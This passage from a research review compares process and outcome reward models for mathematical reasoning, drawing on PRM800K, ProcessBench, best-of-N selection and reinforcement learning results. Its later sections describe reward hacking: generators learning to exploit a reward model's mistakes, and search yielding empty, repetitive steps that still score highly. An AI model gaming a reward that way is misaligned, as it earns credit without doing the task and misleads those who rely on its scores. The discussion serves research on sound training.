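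The model a PRM is built from could also affect how well it transfers. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that PRMs generalise poorly across generators. When two families of PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels guided Llama-3.1-8B's search for solutions, the results were worse than majority voting. A PRM trained on PRM800K generalised better. The paper suggests this may be because it was built from a Qwen mathematics model instead of a Mistral or Llama one.

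In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that PRMs and ORMs performed about equally well with reward-weighted voting, with a slight advantage for the PRMs on hard problems. They used Llemma models with 7 and 34 billion parameters, and reduced the mismatch by fine-tuning the generators on correct steps from PRM800K. They trained the PRMs on PRM800K's labels and the ORMs on up to 32 of the generator's own solutions per problem. Both kinds of reward model were trained only on the three easier levels of MATH and tested on all five.

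Sun, Yu and colleagues also found that the ORM's predictions agreed more closely with the PRM's than with the final-answer labels it had trained on, which likely explains the near-tie. DeepMind's ORM had behaved the same way on GSM8K, so the pattern evidently isn't specific to one dataset. A model trained on both kinds of label still did clearly better than a model trained on either alone. Adding outcome labels to Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no significant gain, probably because those step labels already come from final answers.

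### Better at finding mistakes, but not at choosing answers

The most puzzling results come from Zhang and colleagues at Qwen, who built several PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and tested each in two ways. In the first test, the PRM chose from eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, scoring each solution by the product of its step scores. The second was ProcessBench, where a model must find the first mistake in a solution.

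| Source of step labels | Best-of-8, MATH | Best-of-8, seven benchmarks | ProcessBench, average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 86.9% | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Monte Carlo, hard labels | 87.3% | 65.5% | 40.2 |
| Monte Carlo, soft labels | 86.3% | 64.4% | 40.2 |
| Another language model | 86.8% | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| None (majority voting) | 87.1% | 66.2% | – |

The PRM trained on human labels was by far the best at finding mistakes, but it chose answers no better than the other PRMs and slightly worse than a majority vote. Most of its shortfall across the seven benchmarks comes from Minerva Math and the science questions in MMLU, where it trails the vote by 4.1 and 2.9 points. PRM800K covers neither because all its problems come from MATH, where the difference is only 0.2 points.

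Part of the explanation is that a reward model can improve on voting only if the vote leaves enough problems unsolved. At least one of the eight solutions was correct on 92.0% of the MATH problems, so even perfect choices would have gained only 4.9 points over the vote. OpenAI's generator left far more room. These are the available results on MATH for PRMs trained on PRM800K:

| Study | Generator | Candidates | Selection rule | PRM | Majority voting |
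|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues | GPT-4 base model | 1,860 | Best-of-N | 78.2% | 69.6% |
| Sun, Du and colleagues | Gemma2-2B | 128 | Weighted best-of-N | 35.8% | 17.6% |
| Sun, Du and colleagues | Phi-3-mini | 128 | Weighted best-of-N | 56.2% | 51.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8 | Best-of-N | 86.9% | 87.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64 | Best-of-N | 83.6% | 84.2% |
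| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 8 | Best-of-N | 88.9% | 88.6% |

The PRM still did worse than voting when it had 64 candidates per problem on the 500-problem test, although always choosing a correct solution when one existed would have solved 96.0% of the problems. The small number of candidates therefore doesn't fully explain the PRM's poor result. OpenAI's PRM was probably much larger, and it had been trained on its own generator's mistakes. OpenAI's labellers had also concentrated on wrong answers that its PRM rated highly, which may not be the ones that a Qwen model rates highly.

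Spurious solutions, which reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, also make the two tests disagree. Zhang and colleagues had people check a sample of Qwen's correct answers and found many with faulty reasoning, especially on harder problems. If one of eight candidates is like solution E to the marble problem, which has the right answer despite a mistake, and the other seven have wrong answers, a PRM that overlooks the mistake may choose E and score in best-of-N. A PRM that detects the mistake does better on ProcessBench, but in best-of-N it may choose one of the other seven and lose the point.

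When a ProcessBench solution to a MATH problem reached the right answer despite a mistake, the PRM trained on PRM800K located the mistake 50.0% of the time, compared with 9.6% for the one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. But rejecting such a solution lowers the score only if the solution chosen instead has a wrong answer, so these cases can't explain every problem the PRM lost.

Four public PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which fits this account. This behaviour is natural with Monte Carlo labels, because once a solution has stated its answer there is nothing left to complete, so the last label is whether the answer is right. A PRM trained this way can choose answers well by acting as an ORM at the last step, even if it is poor at locating mistakes. Zhang and colleagues think developers encourage this by tuning PRMs for best-of-N alone.

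Their comparison of two 72-billion-parameter reward models shows that the two skills can be only weakly related. The PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and the ORM 38.9, but their best-of-8 averages were almost the same, at 69.3% and 68.9%. With 64 candidates, the PRM led by 5.8 points on MATH-500, the same margin as in OpenAI's results, but the ORM was 1.3 points ahead on average across six benchmarks. That average weights every benchmark equally, and the ORM's lead comes from AIME 2024, where it solved 11 of 30 problems and the PRM solved seven. The two models were also trained on different data.

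Good step labels and good choices of solution can go together. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on Monte Carlo labels that a second model had confirmed. It scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and beat the majority vote on all seven benchmarks in best-of-8. But *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that a PRM trained without any labels was competitive with supervised ones in best-of-8, so choosing from eight solutions may be too coarse a test to measure the quality of step labels well.

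### Fourteen subjects

OpenAI's exam results suggested that the PRM's lead might extend to other sciences. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this more broadly in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. They started with mathematics, training both kinds of reward model on PRM800K and having them choose from 16 solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The PRM beat the ORM on GSM8K and MATH, consistent with OpenAI's results. The smaller of their two ORMs did worse than majority voting.

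The PRM's lead over the ORM disappeared on MMLU-Pro, a test of ten-option questions in 14 subjects including law, health and history. The two performed about equally across five generators. For training, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 solutions to each question and Llama-3.1-70B labelled the steps. Of the four reward models, an ORM that writes a critique before giving its verdict did best, although it took over 100 times as long per solution. A PRM that writes critiques did worst.

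Llama-3.1-70B's labels in 14 subjects surely contain more mistakes than those of OpenAI's mathematicians. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of PRM800K's step labels, the ordinary PRM quickly became worse at recognising correct solutions. The tie may therefore be due more to automatic labelling than to subjects such as law or history. The question format could also favour the ORM, since a guess among ten options is right 10% of the time and best-of-N gives full credit for a correct guess.

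Lee and colleagues think solution length matters more. If a PRM's score is a product over the $K$ steps, its logarithm is a sum. If each step adds an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, the total variance is $K\sigma^2$, which grows with length. They prove a more general version and show that the ORM's error has a bound that doesn't depend on length. Their data only partly support this argument. Across subjects, the correlation between average solution length and the gain over majority voting was −0.61 for the PRM that writes critiques but only −0.06 for the ordinary PRM, so length can hardly explain why the ordinary PRM lost its lead.

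Lee and colleagues' last explanation is that PRMs trained on labels that stop at the first mistake tend to reject solutions that correct an earlier mistake, even if the final argument is sound. They tested this on the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, and the ORMs were much better at accepting them.

Zhang and colleagues appear to have used the same 521 solutions to show the opposite. They treat the solutions as flawed work that a good PRM should catch, while Lee and colleagues treat them as recoveries that a good reward model should accept. The set probably includes both kinds. A solution that corrects its own mistake deserves a high score and one that is right by luck does not, but both have correct final answers, so the answer alone isn't enough to distinguish them. This matters more now than in 2023, because modern reasoning models often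 revise their work.

### Step scores learned from final answers

Two methods from 2026 try to get useful step scores from cheap outcome labels. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, start from the idea that a solution is wrong if any step is wrong. Their PRM predicts, after each step $t$, the probability $p_t$ that a mistake has occurred so far. It combines these into one prediction for the whole solution:

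$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

Training compares only $\hat p$ with the final-answer label. The weights direct most of the correction to the steps that look most suspicious, and the setting $\alpha$ controls how strongly. If the three predictions are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90, then $\hat p$ is 0.51 when $\alpha$ is 1 and 0.87 when $\alpha$ is 0.2. Using the largest $p_t$ as $\hat p$ failed because the model soon became an ORM, making meaningful predictions only at the last step, where it had the whole solution as input.

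With $\alpha = 1$ and 64 candidates per MATH-500 problem, the method solved 35.4% of problems with a Mistral generator, 67.8% with a Llama one and 71.4% with a Qwen one. Majority voting solved 22.8%, 63.2% and 70.6%, so the gain was once again smallest where majority voting was strongest. On average, the method also beat five other ways of learning step scores without human labels, but the comparison didn't include an ordinary ORM. On ProcessBench it averaged 40.2, far below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got by training the same base model on PRM800K.

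Cleaner outcome labels may close much of that gap. In a separate test, Jia, Fang and colleagues took solutions from PRM800K and derived each whole-solution label from the human step labels, which removes the spurious solutions. With the best value of $\alpha$, their method came close to a PRM trained on every step label. An ORM may therefore be able to learn where mistakes are if its labels are reliable and its training requires it to locate them. OpenAI's small ORM had reliable labels from PRM_large but not that kind of training.

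Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEARNING PROCESS REWARDS VIA REASONING STATE PROPAGATION*, combine both kinds of label and allow for recoveries. For each step, their model predicts the probability $\alpha_t$ that the step breaks a sound argument and the probability $\beta_t$ that it repairs a broken one. (This $\alpha_t$ is unrelated to the setting $\alpha$ above.) If $g_t$ is the probability that the argument is sound after step $t$, then

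$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,\beta_t.$$

Suppose an argument is certainly sound until a step with $\alpha_t = 0.9$, which lowers $g$ to 0.1. If the next step has $\beta_t = 0.8$ and $\alpha_t = 0$, $g$ rises to 0.82. A product of step scores could never recover like this. Training uses the final answer to supervise the last $g_t$, and because this value depends on all the earlier ones, training also adjusts the predictions for earlier steps.

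Gan and colleagues trained a model on step labels from a fifth of PRM800K and outcome labels from a larger set of solutions. They averaged best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 over six generators and five values of N from 8 to 128. The average was 74.4% for the combined method, 73.9% for a model trained only on outcomes, and 69.1% for an ordinary PRM trained only on the step labels.

The test was hard on the ordinary PRM, although the result looks like a reversal of OpenAI's. The test used each model's score at the last step as its score for the whole solution, which works poorly with human labels that stop at the first mistake. More than half of the PRM's average deficit came from one generator, a DeepSeek reasoning model. Choosing among that generator's solutions with the PRM solved 46.0% of problems, less than the 51.6% from picking one at random. On the other five generators, the PRM trailed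 the outcome-trained model by about 2.5 points.

Step labels remained useful for finding mistakes. Removing them lowered the combined method's score by only 0.2 points in best-of-N but by 9.6 on ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues had also found this difference between selecting solutions and finding mistakes.

### The "negative alignment tax"

Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is safer than outcome supervision because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, while a model trained on outcomes could learn to exploit a flawed measure of success. The performance lost by using a safer method is called an alignment tax. Since process supervision also gave better results in their experiments, they wrote that it has a "negative alignment tax", and they hoped this would encourage developers to adopt it.

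The safety part of this claim is about what a generator learns when it trains on a reward. The experiments don't test this, because OpenAI only chose among finished solutions and judged each choice by its final answer. The performance part could also fail in training if the generator learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Searching with a PRM optimizes against its scores more strongly than best-of-N does, so it may suggest what would happen in training. Snell and colleagues tried beam search, which scores partial solutions and continues only the highest-scoring ones. On easy problems, beam search became less accurate as they allowed more search, while best-of-N did not. Some searches produced solutions that ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others produced solutions only one or two steps long. The PRM apparently scored these solutions highly even though they were no better.

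### Step rewards in reinforcement learning

The early training results favoured step rewards. *Math-Shepherd* trained Mistral-7B with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, giving a reward either after each step or only at the end. When the model gave one answer per problem, its accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0% with step rewards and to 31.3% with an ORM's reward. LLaMA2-7B's accuracy rose from 19.2% to 21.6% with step rewards and to 20.8% with the ORM's.

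But training also made the PRM less useful for selection. Before PPO, it beat majority voting over Mistral's solutions by 37.3% to 35.1%. After step-by-step PPO, majority voting led by 42.3% to 41.1%. *Math-Shepherd* attributes this to the original reward model being too weak to supervise the improved generator. The generator may also have learned to make mistakes that the PRM misses.

Sun, Yu and colleagues found a larger benefit with human labels. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llemma model that started at 19.8% on MATH-500. PPO with final-answer rewards on problems of every level raised its score to 25.6%. With final-answer rewards on only the easier problems and a PRM's step rewards on every problem, PPO raised the same starting model to 29.4%. The PRM had learned from human labels on the easier levels alone, so its step rewards let the model practise on hard problems without an answer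 key.

Later work gives a less favourable picture. As Gan and colleagues note, DeepSeek-R1 showed in 2025 that rewards for verified final answers can greatly improve reasoning without step labels. Such training often uses GRPO, an algorithm that samples several solutions to a problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If all of them are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. Gan and colleagues used step scores only in those cases and kept final-answer rewards for the rest. Their results, in per cent, cover six sets of mathematics problems:

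| Training | AIME | MATH-500 | Average of six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
| GRPO with final answers only | 23.3 | 88.2 | 63.0 |
| With a PRM trained on PRM800K step labels | 16.7 | 83.4 | 59.0 |
| With step scores learned from outcomes | 31.1 | 86.2 | 62.9 |
| With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 31.1 | 86.8 | 63.3 |
| With the combined method | 38.9 | 88.4 | 65.4 |

Adding the PRM trained on human labels eliminated the average gain from GRPO. But this PRM was trained on only a fifth of PRM800K. The solutions it scored also all contained a mistake, and OpenAI's labels don't cover steps after the first one.

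The combined method did best, but its lead over GRPO comes entirely from AIME. On the other five sets, it averaged 70.7% and GRPO averaged 70.9%. Step rewards may help most on very hard problems, where whole groups of attempts fail, but one set of contest problems is weak evidence for that. Jia, Fang and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning with PRMs is prone to reward hacking, where a model earns high rewards without doing the task better. They suggest retraining the PRM alongside the generator, which is easier when the PRM needs only outcome labels.

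These training results all measure final-answer accuracy, so they don't show whether step rewards make the reasoning sounder. In an example from Sun, Yu and colleagues, a Llemma model is asked for the surface area, in square inches, of a cube with a volume of one cubic foot. Before PPO, it doesn't convert feet to inches and answers 6 instead of 864. After PPO with PRM800K, it makes the same mistake in a solution of seven short, tidy lines.
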